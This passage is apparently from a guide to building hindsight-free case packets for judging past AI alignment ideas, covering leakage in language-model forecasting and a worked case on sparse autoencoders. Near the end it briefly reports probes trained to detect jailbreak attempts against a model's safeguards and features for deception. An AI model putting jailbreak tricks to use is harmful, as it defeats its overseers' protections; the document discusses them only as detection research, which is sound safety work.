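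Masking may also fail to hide the case. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that models can often work out the missing names and dates from the surrounding text. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes replacing identifying details with similar ones from another text, which makes the disguise less obvious. But in a dossier, a swap that attributed a large company's experiment to a small university group would mislead the judge about who could follow it up.

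Most alignment cases are therefore better left undisguised. If a researcher's name would identify the case, the preparer can replace it with a description that was true at the vantage date, such as "a doctoral student with one earlier paper on the subject". If a method's name later became famous, the preparer can replace it with a neutral label in every document. The preparer should leave the numbers and arguments unchanged. If most judges still recognise the idea, the preparer needs a more obscure case.

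## Who should prepare the packet?

Judges who redact their own packets will often learn the outcome, because they have to read a passage that reveals it before they can remove it. A partner can keep the outcome from the judge, but knowing the outcome may affect which documents the partner includes. A person working alone can let a program choose the documents, but that doesn't remove what they already know about the outcome. A language model can prepare the packet quickly and cheaply, but its training data probably includes the outcome.

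### Working with a partner

A partner offers the best protection when the judge has never heard of the idea. The work goes in this order:

1. The judge and the partner agree in writing how to draw the idea and how to choose the documents.
2. The partner draws the idea, gathers the documents and redacts them. The judge doesn't yet know which idea it is.
3. A third person, who does not know the outcome, looks at the packet's form without its arguments and guesses what happened.
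4. The judge sees the question and, before opening the packet, writes down anything they already know about the idea and its fate.

The declaration should allow for partial knowledge, such as "I think this went quiet, maybe 70% sure". To avoid preparing a packet the judge can't use, the partner can first show the judge a list of forty ideas, most of which will never become packets, and ask which outcomes they know. The judge should also note if they recognise the case partway through reading.

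In the third step, the guesser first sees only the question and guesses the outcome. Then the partner adds the documents' titles, dates, lengths and order, and the guesser tries again. If guesses are much better the second time, those details may reveal something about the outcome.

One case can't settle this. With ten yes/no cases, someone tossing a coin will get eight or more right about 5% of the time. If seven of the ten answers are no, someone who always guesses no will get seven right, so the guesser needs to beat seven. The guesser's reasons are useful even for a single case. For example, the guesser might notice that the only sceptical post is also the only one with its full comment thread. The partner should then change the rule for every packet, because changing only one would make it look unusual.

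### How a partner can tilt the documents

Suppose a search for externalized reasoning oversight returns 24 documents from before 2023, half hopeful and half doubtful, and the packet has room for 12. A partner who knows that many groups later published on the idea may find the hopeful documents more substantial and pick eight of them and four doubtful ones. Every document is genuine and correctly dated, so checking them for leaks turns up nothing. But a judge will get the right answer just by siding with the majority of the packet, and the same will happen if the partner favors doubtful documents for an idea that failed.

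The partner's knowledge can also affect how long they search. A partner who remembers which objection proved right may keep searching until they find someone who made it, but stop after ten minutes when searching for any other objection.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, count this kind of selection as leakage even when all the text is old. Their example is a collection of financial news covering only firms that survived to a later date.

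An automated system can have the same fault. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting programs on old questions from the betting site Polymarket, and let them read only Reddit posts from before each question's cutoff. But it chose the questions using a model that knew each result and scored how strongly earlier posts supported it, and kept only those with strong evidence. The final set of 216 questions therefore probably leaves out many events that people on Reddit misjudged, which would make reading the posts look more useful than it is.

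The best defence is a fixed rule with a random draw, which leaves the partner little to choose. If the idea is obscure, the partner may not already know the outcome, and can finish the packet before looking it up and writing the outcome key. Redaction will probably reveal some of the outcome to the partner, so the choice of documents should be final before redaction starts.

### The case manager in forensic science

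Forensic laboratories have a similar problem, because an examiner who has heard that the suspect confessed may see a match in a smudged fingerprint. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologist Itiel Dror, with David Charlton and Ailsa Péron, tested five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each examiner received two prints that they had declared a match about five years earlier, but a colleague told them that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three examiners now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still called them a match.

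In 2011, Dror and Greg Hampikian gave DNA evidence from a real rape case to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts, who knew the details, had concluded that they could not exclude the suspect. Only one of the 17 agreed; 12 excluded him and 4 found the evidence inconclusive.

Dror and others recommend dividing the work between a case manager and an examiner. The case manager reads the whole file, deals with the police, and decides what the examiner needs and when. The case manager hands over the suspect's sample only after the examiner has studied the trace from the crime scene and written down what it shows. They call this linear sequential unmasking. An examiner who saw the suspect's print first might read its features into a smudged print from the scene.

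There is better evidence that context sways examiners than that case managers make them more accurate. The fingerprint study was tiny, and the two groups of DNA analysts may have differed in more than what they knew. In 2013, a police handwriting unit in Victoria, Australia, described using such a scheme in routine work, which suggests that it is practical.

A dossier's partner can do the same job as a forensic case manager. They shouldn't discuss the case with the judge, but they can control the order of reading. For example, they can hand over the arguments without the authors' names, let the judge note an opinion, and then supply the names. The judge can then consider who made an objection and still have a record of their own opinion from before they knew. The partner needs a stricter rule for choosing material than a case manager does, because the partner can look up what happened, while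 a case manager usually doesn't know whether the suspect is guilty.

### Working alone

Someone working alone can still avoid knowing in advance which idea they will judge and what the documents contain. They can combine several years' lists into a pool of, say, 300 ideas and mark the 60 whose outcomes they know. A script then draws an idea from the other 240.

The script should also download the documents, remove the vote totals, tags and links, and save the result without displaying it. Ye and colleagues put the date limit in the database query itself, so they didn't need to rely on the forecasting program to apply it. Likewise, filtering the documents before anyone sees them is safer than relying on a person to stop scrolling at December 2022.

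Saving the pages before anyone knows the outcome, as FutureSearch does for its forecasting questions, is even better. Someone who saved the writings on a current alignment idea today would have a packet for 2029 with nothing to redact, but would need a judge who hadn't followed the idea since.

A delay between preparing and judging the packet helps when the preparer accidentally sees a small detail. Someone who glimpses a title while testing the script will probably forget it within a month or two, especially if they prepare twenty cases together and open them in random order. We can only guess how long the delay should be.

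Someone working alone will still remember that an idea became famous, however long they wait. They also can't redact a document without reading it, so they have to leave out any document whose early text is uncertain, which makes the packet thinner. Finally, they have to settle the outcome after giving their own verdict, and may be tempted to decide a borderline case in their favour. Questions that depend on a count or a date suit them best.

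### Language models as preparers

A language model can safely fetch pages, sort them by date and mark suspicious passages, because a person or a simple program can check the results. Having it write summaries is much riskier. Sarkar and Vafa gave a model transcripts of companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019 and asked what risks each company would face in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Pandemics or disease outbreaks came up 3.6 times as often as in answers about risks for 2019. A careful reader would catch the term "COVID-19" but could easily miss the extra attention to pandemics. If a preparer asked a model to summarise the objections to an idea as of 2022, its summary could similarly give too much space to the one that later mattered.

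Letting the model choose the most important documents is risky for the same reason. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) point out in *The Memorization Problem* that importance may be obvious only in hindsight. The packet should therefore contain nothing that the model wrote or selected. A few lines of code can check that every sentence in the packet appears word for word in a saved original.

*Reconstruction* (2026) automates much of the preparation for published papers. For each paper, a program builds a reading list of works from before its publication date and gives them anonymous labels. A language model then tries to work out what the paper proposed without seeing its title or abstract. The date limit and frozen reading lists would suit a dossier, but a list built around a known paper can point towards that paper. A preparer should instead build the list around a question that people were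 asking at the time.

### Can a model forget what happened next?

A model could read a packet in minutes, so it would be a convenient test reader before a person spends hours on it. But most current models were trained on text describing the outcomes of older cases, and telling them to ignore it works poorly.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and to predict whether economic growth in each quarter would be above or below its long-run average. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before the 2010 cutoff and 98.0% for quarters after it. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time, but there were only five of these. In a later version of the paper, they conclude that when a model has seen the result, no one can tell from its answer whether it was forecasting or remembering.

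High accuracy alone doesn't prove that a model used later information, because the model might simply forecast well. Crane, Karra and Soto looked for more direct evidence in *Total Recall?* (2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for each quarter's economic growth as first published and told it to use no later information. They then compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise (actual growth minus what professional forecasters had expected). Between 1990 and 2024, excluding 2020, each extra point of surprise growth was associated with an estimate about 0.16 points higher for the quarter before. This link appeared only after they controlled for expected growth and for growth in the current and earlier quarters, and they call the evidence preliminary.

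In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked models to imagine that it was, for example, July 2014, and to list that year's notable papers in a field of computer science. This is the closest task to reading alignment papers. GPT-4o's leakage rate was 82% without a warning and 86% when it was told to use nothing later. The lowest rate for any model and prompt was 38.5%, from Gemini 1.5 Pro when it had to check its own answer. Some leaks are minor, since a paper from September 2014 would count as one.

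The same instruction worked much better on share prices, cutting GPT-4o's leakage from 87% to 7%. But the average gap between the model's predictions and human analysts' rose from $72 to $491, and a model that avoids the right answer by guessing wildly isn't useful as a test reader either.

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes a way to check whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore later knowledge. One prompt gives the state of the American economy in May 2005, forbids any other knowledge from after May 2002, and asks for the interest rate a year ahead. The model Kimi K2 explained at length how it had reasoned from the 1990s and answered 5.0%, which was exactly right. To find out whether such answers come from memory, the researchers keep the statistics and the forbidden period the same but move "today" to a date well after the model's release. A model that really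 ignored later events should give the same range of forecasts for both dates.

None of the models they tested passed. Failing doesn't prove that a model remembered the answer, because the fake date might itself have confused it, and passing wouldn't prove that it had forgotten. The test would also be hard to use on a packet, because the documents would still reveal their period if somebody changed all the dates.

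Better instructions help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. On questions whose answers depended indirectly on later events, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later facts. Judging a research idea requires long reasoning about indirect causes, and both the long reasoning and the indirectness caused trouble here.

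Many of these experiments used models from 2024, and newer ones may follow instructions better. They have probably also memorised more, and Liu and colleagues found more leakage where models recalled events better. If a recent model predicts an outcome correctly, the preparer can't tell whether the packet revealed the outcome or the model recalled it from training. If the model's predictions are no better than chance, that is mild evidence that the packet doesn't reveal the outcome.

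### Checking a model's reasons claim by claim

In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) measure how much of a model's stated reasoning depends on later information. A program splits the reasoning into single factual claims and checks whether each could have been known at the vantage date. Some claims can be classified without a search, such as "the Court ruled 6–3" (always a leak if the task is to predict the ruling) and "the Court has nine justices" (never a leak). Others need a search for the date when they first became public.

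The program then weights each claim by its influence on the prediction. It adds the claims in many random orders and averages how much the prediction changes when each one enters. This average is the claim's Shapley value, written φ. If ℓ is 1 for a leaked claim and 0 for any other, the leakage rate is

Σ|φ|ℓ / Σ|φ|.

Suppose three claims have values of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the first is a leak. The rate is 0.30/0.50, or 60%, although only one claim in three leaked.

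Zhang and colleagues also built TimeSPEC, a system to prevent leaks. One model searches for sources from before the cutoff and drafts a prediction with reasons. A second step checks every claim. If any fails, the system writes a new draft from the approved claims and fresh searches, and checks that draft too. The final prediction may use only the task description and the approved claims.

They tried it on 98 Supreme Court cases, 152 basketball contracts and 100 stock rankings, and compared it with a model given no date instruction and a model given only that instruction. Each cell in the table gives the performance, then the weighted leakage rate.

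| Task and measure | No instruction | Instruction only | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court rulings (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.205; 0.3% | 0.201; 0.1% | 0.228; 0.8% |
| Salaries (relative error, lower is better) | 0.256; 24.0% | 0.344; 16.9% | 0.379; 6.0% |
| Share rankings (correlation, higher is better) | 0.543; 17.1% | 0.523; 3.4% | 0.167; 0.1% |

The model had to rank the shares by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the markets. The instruction cut the measured leakage by 80%, but the rankings stayed almost as accurate. The most likely explanation is that the model stopped mentioning the pandemic but kept using what it had learned about it. The measure can only detect leaks that a model writes down. It also excludes opinions, so it would miss a leak if a model called the right objection "the most serious" without citing a later fact as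 the reason.

TimeSPEC did much better on the shares, probably because its final step excluded most of what the model remembered. A preparer could likewise require a source dated before the vantage date for every factual sentence in a packet's background notes. The full system needs many model calls for each case, which is excessive for a dossier of ten documents.

### Models that stop at a date

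A model whose training data contained nothing about the outcome would not need to disregard it. Researchers have trained several models only on old text. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* was trained on English text from before 1931, and the model in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) has an even earlier cutoff. However, neither model could interpret an argument about overseeing a language model.

In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models with more recent cutoffs, one for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2022 model would have the right cutoff for a packet dated 31 December 2022. But these models can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, so a 20,000-word packet would need more than a dozen separate readings. On a test of simple instructions, such as keeping to a length limit, the 2024 model scored 31.3% on average.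 It couldn't reliably fill in a verdict form, let alone weigh a technical dispute.

*SciTBERT* (2026) describes another series of yearly models, from 2013 to 2025, trained on papers, patents and web text. These models learn to fill in missing words and don't write answers, but with some adaptation the 2022 model might help a preparer find documents on related subjects without using associations that people formed later.

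The more promising test readers are ordinary models trained before the outcome. Ye and colleagues used nine such models in *Hindcast*. Access to old Reddit posts improved the Brier scores of eight of them, and the best score fell from 0.214 without the posts to 0.179 with them. But the models did worse on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a song would top the chart. They treated fans' excitement as evidence, and would have done better by assuming that most songs don't reach number one. A packet full of enthusiastic comments could mislead them in the same way.

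For a dossier, the decisive result should come after the model's release, since later stages of training can add information from after the official cutoff. Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, so it could read a packet dated 31 December 2024 about a question settled in 2026. *HindSight* (2026) sets the vantage date for the same model at June 2023, six months before its training data ends in December 2023, and calls the gap a safety margin. The gap instead creates a risk of leakage, because the model may have read six months of the research it is supposed to anticipate.

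An older model is not a substitute for a human judge, but it can show that a packet is intelligible, that the question is clear, and perhaps that the preparer's wording doesn't make the answer obvious.

### A workable division of labour

Most people would do best to pair up with a colleague and prepare cases for each other. A script draws the idea and downloads the documents, and a language model marks possible leaks. The partner makes the cuts and writes the outcome key last. A third person spends half an hour on the guessing check, and an older model can do a test reading if its training cutoff is early enough.

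The hours below are estimates for one case of about ten documents. Nobody has measured them, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Task | Who does it | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the idea and write the question | Partner, with a script | 0.5 |
| Search for and choose the documents | Partner, with a script | 2.5 |
| Check the marked passages, redact and keep the log | Partner | 2 |
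| Guess the outcome from the form | Third person | 0.5 |
| Write the outcome key | Partner | 1.5 |
| Declare prior knowledge, read and judge | Judge | 2.5 |

That makes 9.5 hours in all, plus perhaps 10 hours at the start to write and test the scripts. Seven of the 9.5 hours go into preparation, so it is worth using each packet more than once. If five people judge the same case, the preparation works out to about an hour and a half per judge. Someone working alone skips the redaction and the guessing check, so they might spend seven hours on a case, but they should expect to recognise and discard more cases.

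## How does one case run from packet to score?

By the middle of 2024, several groups of researchers were trying to understand the inner workings of language models with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Some hoped it would help make models safe, and others doubted it was useful in practice. The judge in this case must predict, as of 1 June 2024, how the method will fare over the following year. Readers who don't know the answer can write down their own verdict before the heading "Opening the outcome key".

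### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it may rise for several unrelated things. The usual explanation in 2024 was superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has numbers by spreading each concept across many numbers, so that the concepts overlap.

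A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection. Researchers call each pattern a feature. If x is the original list, x̂ is the rewritten version and cᵢ is the strength of feature i (never negative), training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ cᵢ

The left-hand term penalises an inaccurate copy. The right-hand term penalises the use of features, so most strengths end up at zero. The constant α sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it stands for. The method needs no examples labelled in advance, so it could in principle find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

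### The question card

The card sets out the question and the rules for deciding it. A baseline is an ordinary method that a new one has to beat. For changing a model's behaviour, a baseline could be an instruction in the prompt. For detecting something in a text, it could be a linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to the model's activations.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Vantage date | 1 June 2024 |
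| Horizon | 1 June 2025 |
| Question | Will published head-to-head tests favour sparse autoencoders over simple baselines on most of the practical tasks tried? |
| Practical task | A job somebody would want done with a language model even if they had no interest in how the model works |
| Tests that count | Those first made public between the two dates that compare a sparse autoencoder with at least one simpler method on the same data |
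| Counting | Each task counts once. If several works test it, the one with the most datasets or concepts decides |
| "Yes" | Sparse autoencoders beat the best simple method on more than half the tasks. A tie is not a win |
| "Unresolved" | Researchers have tested fewer than three tasks |
| Borderline cases | A third person decides without seeing the verdict |

The counting rule prevents one popular task from outweighing all the others. The question comes from a dispute already under way in May 2024, as the earlier advice on wording recommends.

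### The documents

The case for the method starts with evidence that people can understand its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on two small models. To measure how understandable a feature was, they had a language model describe it from texts that activated it, then use the description to predict its activity on other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

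The features scored higher on average than individual numbers or the patterns found by standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers, or stages of the model's processing, and almost vanished in the last one. Scores also varied between features, from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five in one early layer. In another experiment, the researchers changed how a model completed sentences about who gave what to whom. They needed to edit fewer features than with principal component analysis, a standard way of splitting data into patterns.

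In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which reported readable features in a one-layer model. Some features responded to Arabic script and others to DNA sequences. Commercial models are far larger, so an obvious worry was that the method would not scale to them.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues addressed that worry in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (21 May 2024). They applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling, and trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. Others responded to deception, insecure code and biological weapons.

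The paper also contains reasons for doubt. The autoencoders' copies missed up to 35% of the variation in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers warned against reading too much into the existence of a feature for lying, since a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies. They also had trouble measuring how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present, which matters to anyone who wants to use features as warning signs.

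Casper (2024) replied the same day in *EIS XIII*, arguing that Anthropic had shown hand-picked examples and had not compared the method with others on practical tasks. He did not think the research was misguided, and he cited other work in which sparse autoencoders had been useful. But he thought interpretability would help safety only if it could compete with the alternatives.

On 5 May, Casper had made ten predictions about the Anthropic paper. The Manifold prediction market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces them. He gave 80% or more to three kinds of demonstration, such as having people look at what activates a feature. He gave 25% or less to seven harder achievements, including 20% to beating LoRA, a low-compute form of extra training that adjusts a small number of added weights. By his own assessment, the paper did the three likely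 things and none of the seven unlikely ones. The preparer should copy the predictions from Casper's original post, because the market page also shows how the market ended.

These four documents contain almost no direct comparison with a practical baseline, so a fifth is worth adding. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. The team's full update, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024), includes a test of steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its answers in some direction. Steering with a single anger feature worked better than an existing method for making the model sound angry.

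### A leak in Casper's post

The GreaterWrong copy of Casper's post ends with a list of five posts that link to it. Three are from May 2024, but one is from 18 June and another from 11 October. The October title is relevant to the question, so the preparer removes the whole list and records the title in the sealed log.

The same copy shows the comments without their dates. One of them links to a post on X whose ID encodes the time of posting, 7 June 2024, so at least that part of the comment is too late. The preparer has to look up every comment's date before including it. Some comments are useful enough to justify the effort. For example, one reader noticed that a feature for dangerous AI was only weakly active on a text about machines programmed to destroy all other technology, and that comment belongs in the packet if it is early enough.

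| Document | First public | Copy to use |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2023 | First arXiv version |
| Bricken and colleagues | October 2023 | Archive capture from before the vantage date |
| Nanda | 19 April 2024 | Early capture of the forum post |
| Templeton and colleagues | 21 May 2024 | Capture from the eleven days before the vantage date |
| Casper | 21 May 2024 | Early capture, with comments up to the vantage date |

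### The verdict form

The judge fills in the form after reading the packet and before discussing it with anyone. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Probability of "yes", if the question resolves | 60% |
| Probability of "unresolved" | 5% |
| Decision: fund, wait or drop | Fund one researcher for six months to run head-to-head tests |
| Reason 1 | The features are easier to read than neurons, and the method now works on a commercial model |
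| Reason 2 | In the one steering comparison in the packet, a feature beat the existing method |
| Reason 3 | A detector that uses a few meaningful features should ignore accidental patterns in its training data, so it should cope better with unfamiliar text |
| What would change my mind | A test on at least 20 datasets in which a linear probe with the same training examples does better on most |
| Prior knowledge | I have heard of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. I don't know of any later comparisons |

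The decision is separate from the probability because a method's chance of success doesn't settle whether to fund the work. A cheap test of a method with a 20% chance of success may be worth funding, while a large programme built on a method with a 60% chance may not be. "Fund" means paying for a stated piece of work now. "Wait" means looking again after a specific event, which the judge has to write down, and "drop" means not planning to look again.

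Three reasons are enough to show the judge's thinking without inviting padding. The field for what would change the judge's mind is the hardest to fill in well. An answer like "better evidence" is useless because nobody could later tell whether it had arrived.

### Sealing the verdict

The simplest way to seal a verdict is to email it to the partner, who then has a dated copy that the judge can't alter. The partner should finish the outcome key before opening the email, because a partner who has seen "60% yes" might unintentionally settle a borderline task for or against the judge.

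A judge who works alone, or who wants strangers to check the record, can publish a hash instead. A hash is a short string computed from a text; SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. The judge posts the hash somewhere public that records the date, such as a forum comment, and publishes the form after the reveal. Anyone can then compute the form's hash and compare it with the posted one.

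The verdict stays secret in the meantime, so it can't influence other people who will judge the same packet. This works only if the hashed text is hard to guess. If the judge hashes only "60", a colleague can hash all 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 in a fraction of a second and see which one matches.

To prevent this, the judge adds a random string to the text before hashing it. On a Mac, these two commands add one to the end of the form and print the hash:

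```
openssl rand -hex 16 >> verdict.txt
shasum -a 256 verdict.txt
```

The string has 32 characters and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The colleague would now have to try every percentage with every possible string. At a trillion guesses a second, that would take far longer than the age of the universe. The full form is already harder to guess than a bare number, but the string is easy to add, so it makes sense to include it every time.

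The judge has to keep the exact file. If a text editor later changes the line endings, or the judge loses the random string, the hashes won't match and the judge can't prove what the verdict was.

Even with hashing, a judge could cheat by publishing one hash for a verdict of 10% and another for 90%, then revealing only the one that scores better. The remedy is to allow only one numbered hash per case and to count any unrevealed verdict as a failure. A hash also can't show that the judge didn't know the outcome, so the field for prior knowledge still depends on the judge's honesty.

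Readers who want to commit a verdict of their own should do so now.

### Opening the outcome key

The answer is "no". Three groups published large comparisons in early 2025, and simpler methods did better in all of them.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tested two tasks on two of Google's Gemma models. It used 500 concepts for each of the four layers studied, and another language model wrote texts with and without each concept.

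For detection, each method had to pick out the texts that contained the concept. The measure was the chance that a method scored a text with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. Sparse autoencoders averaged 0.695. The best method, which averaged 0.942, simply subtracts the average activations of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Even a program that only counted words reached 0.914.

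For steering, each method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers. A language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, and LoRA scored 0.615. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.165, although they beat several other ways of editing activations.

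In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising a front-page headline. They expected sparse autoencoders to help most in hard conditions, so they tried very few training examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels and test texts that differed from the training texts.

They then considered a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on a validation set (examples held back for this choice) and uses it on new data. Adding sparse autoencoders to the available methods made the final results slightly worse on average when there was plenty of good data, and brought no meaningful gain when examples were few or classes were lopsided. They also compared sparse autoencoders directly with ordinary classifiers on wrong labels and changed texts, and the ordinary classifiers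 did better there too.

In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training detectors to spot harmful requests. The training data included some known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, and the detectors were then tested on requests with new tricks. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new tricks. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit its own training data. One with about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse on the new tricks. Extra training on conversations closed only about half the gap.

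The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders, which had been a main goal less than a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a wider change in the team's work, from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving specific safety problems.

Anthropic's team made a similar change later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year had moved towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and a concern that models increasingly think without writing their reasoning down. The update came 18 months after the horizon and doesn't compare sparse autoencoders with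 baselines, so the outcome key includes it only as background, and it does not affect the resolution.

We can now open the sealed log too. The title from October 2024 was "EIS XIV: Is mechanistic interpretability about to be practically useful?" A judge who saw this leaked title would probably have moved towards "yes", which would have made the verdict worse.

### Applying the rule

The card requires a count of tasks, including any that the three large comparisons missed. Kantamneni and colleagues' literature review includes two further tests, both from late 2024. Farrell and colleagues found sparse autoencoders less effective than baselines at making a model forget facts about biological weapons. Karvonen and colleagues found them more effective than baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, when labelled examples were scarce.

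| Task | Did sparse autoencoders win? |
|---|---|
| Steering answers towards a concept | No |
| Detecting a concept or property in text | No |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | No |
| Finding flaws in a dataset | No, a tie |
| Stopping a model from writing regular expressions | Yes |
| Suggesting hypotheses about labelled texts | Yes, on a generous reading |

On the fourth task, sparse autoencoders found problems, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods. The last row is included, despite some doubt, because Smith and colleagues mention such work as a sign that the method has some promise.

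That makes two wins in six tasks, and four were needed for a "yes". A reader would have to reverse two rows to change the answer.

Kantamneni and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2025, and the conference version came out that July. The rule about dates matters here too, because dating the paper by formal publication would have put it after the horizon and left it out of the count.

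### What stays arguable

The "no" is narrower than it looks because the three large comparisons are not independent evidence. All three used Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had trained for its own Gemma models, so an unusual defect in that set would have affected them all. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda also worked on two of the comparisons, the February paper and the DeepMind report. However, Kantamneni and colleagues did repeat their main experiments with different autoencoders on a Llama model.

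The feature labels may also be part of the problem. A program wrote these short descriptions of what each feature meant, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often covered particular words and missed more abstract ideas. When they used 144 labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, not far below the best method, but steering did not improve.

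In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the 2025 result on steering. They used labelled data to choose and describe the features, which brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. This large improvement suggests that the 2025 result understated what the features can do. But it came a year after the horizon, and "close to LoRA" would not have been a win under the card's rule. Simple prompting was well ahead of LoRA in Wu and colleagues' tests. Part of the method's appeal was also that it needed no labels, and this approach gives that up.

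Another objection is that the tasks favoured the baselines. Somebody has to know what to look for and supply examples to train a linear probe. Sparse autoencoders might be most useful when nobody knows what to look for, but it is hard to set up a fair comparison on such tasks. For example, the DeepMind researchers quickly found with their autoencoders that harmful and harmless requests in their training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected the difference, which probably helped the probes. They think they could have found the problem another way with more time, but they still regard sparse autoencoders as useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

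The horizon mattered less than it might have. Kantamneni and colleagues had posted an earlier study a few months before their paper, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they call the later results "substantially more negative". A judge who resolved the question at the end of 2024 would have had fewer tests to go on, with more hopeful results.

Researchers now dispute even the idea that led them to build sparse autoencoders. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known early examples, and that most neurons can be understood directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that ordinary neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. If this holds up, sparse autoencoders were built to solve a much smaller problem than people thought.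 An advantage of the card's narrow question is that it can be answered without settling this dispute.

Whoever writes the card after 2025 knows the answer, and choosing or grouping the tasks differently could have made the result closer. The card's rules can't remove this weakness. The case is also well known and was not drawn at random, so it is better for learning the procedure than for measuring anyone's judgment.

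### Scoring the probability

The invented judge gave 60% to "yes". The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

(p − o)² = (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

Lower scores are better. A verdict of 50% always scores 0.25, so the judge did worse on this case than a coin flip. A verdict of 20% would have scored 0.04. Some people add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so each record should include the version used.

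The judge gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Suppose it believes that "yes" has a 60% chance. Saying 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Saying 100% to sound decisive gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, which is worse because lower scores are better.

The relative log score compares the judge with a baseline forecast. It uses only the probability that each of them gave to what actually happened. The judge gave 40% to "no" and a coin flip gives it 50%:

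ln 0.4 − ln 0.5 = −0.916 − (−0.693) ≈ −0.22

The score depends only on the ratio of the judge's probability for the truth to the coin-flip baseline's. Higher is better for this score, and zero means a tie with the baseline. In this case the ratio is 0.8, so the score is ln 0.8, or about −0.22.

The log score penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A judge who gave "yes" 99% would have had a Brier score of 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible, and a relative log score of −3.9. At 100%, the relative log score would have been minus infinity, so it is sensible to limit verdicts to between 1% and 99% and to state that limit on the form.

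The 5% for "unresolved" gets a separate Brier score. The question did resolve, so this score is 0.05², or 0.0025. This way, a judge doesn't lose points on the main question for giving some probability to a lack of tests.

A score can also rate a piece of research against expectations. Casper gave the Anthropic paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p for each thing it didn't, where p was the probability he had assigned to that thing. His ten probabilities add up to 3.74 and the paper did three of the ten things, so it scored 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. Casper's own average Brier score on those predictions is about 0.02, which is excellent. But he judged for himself which predictions had come true, and several were close to certain.

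### What can replace the crowd?

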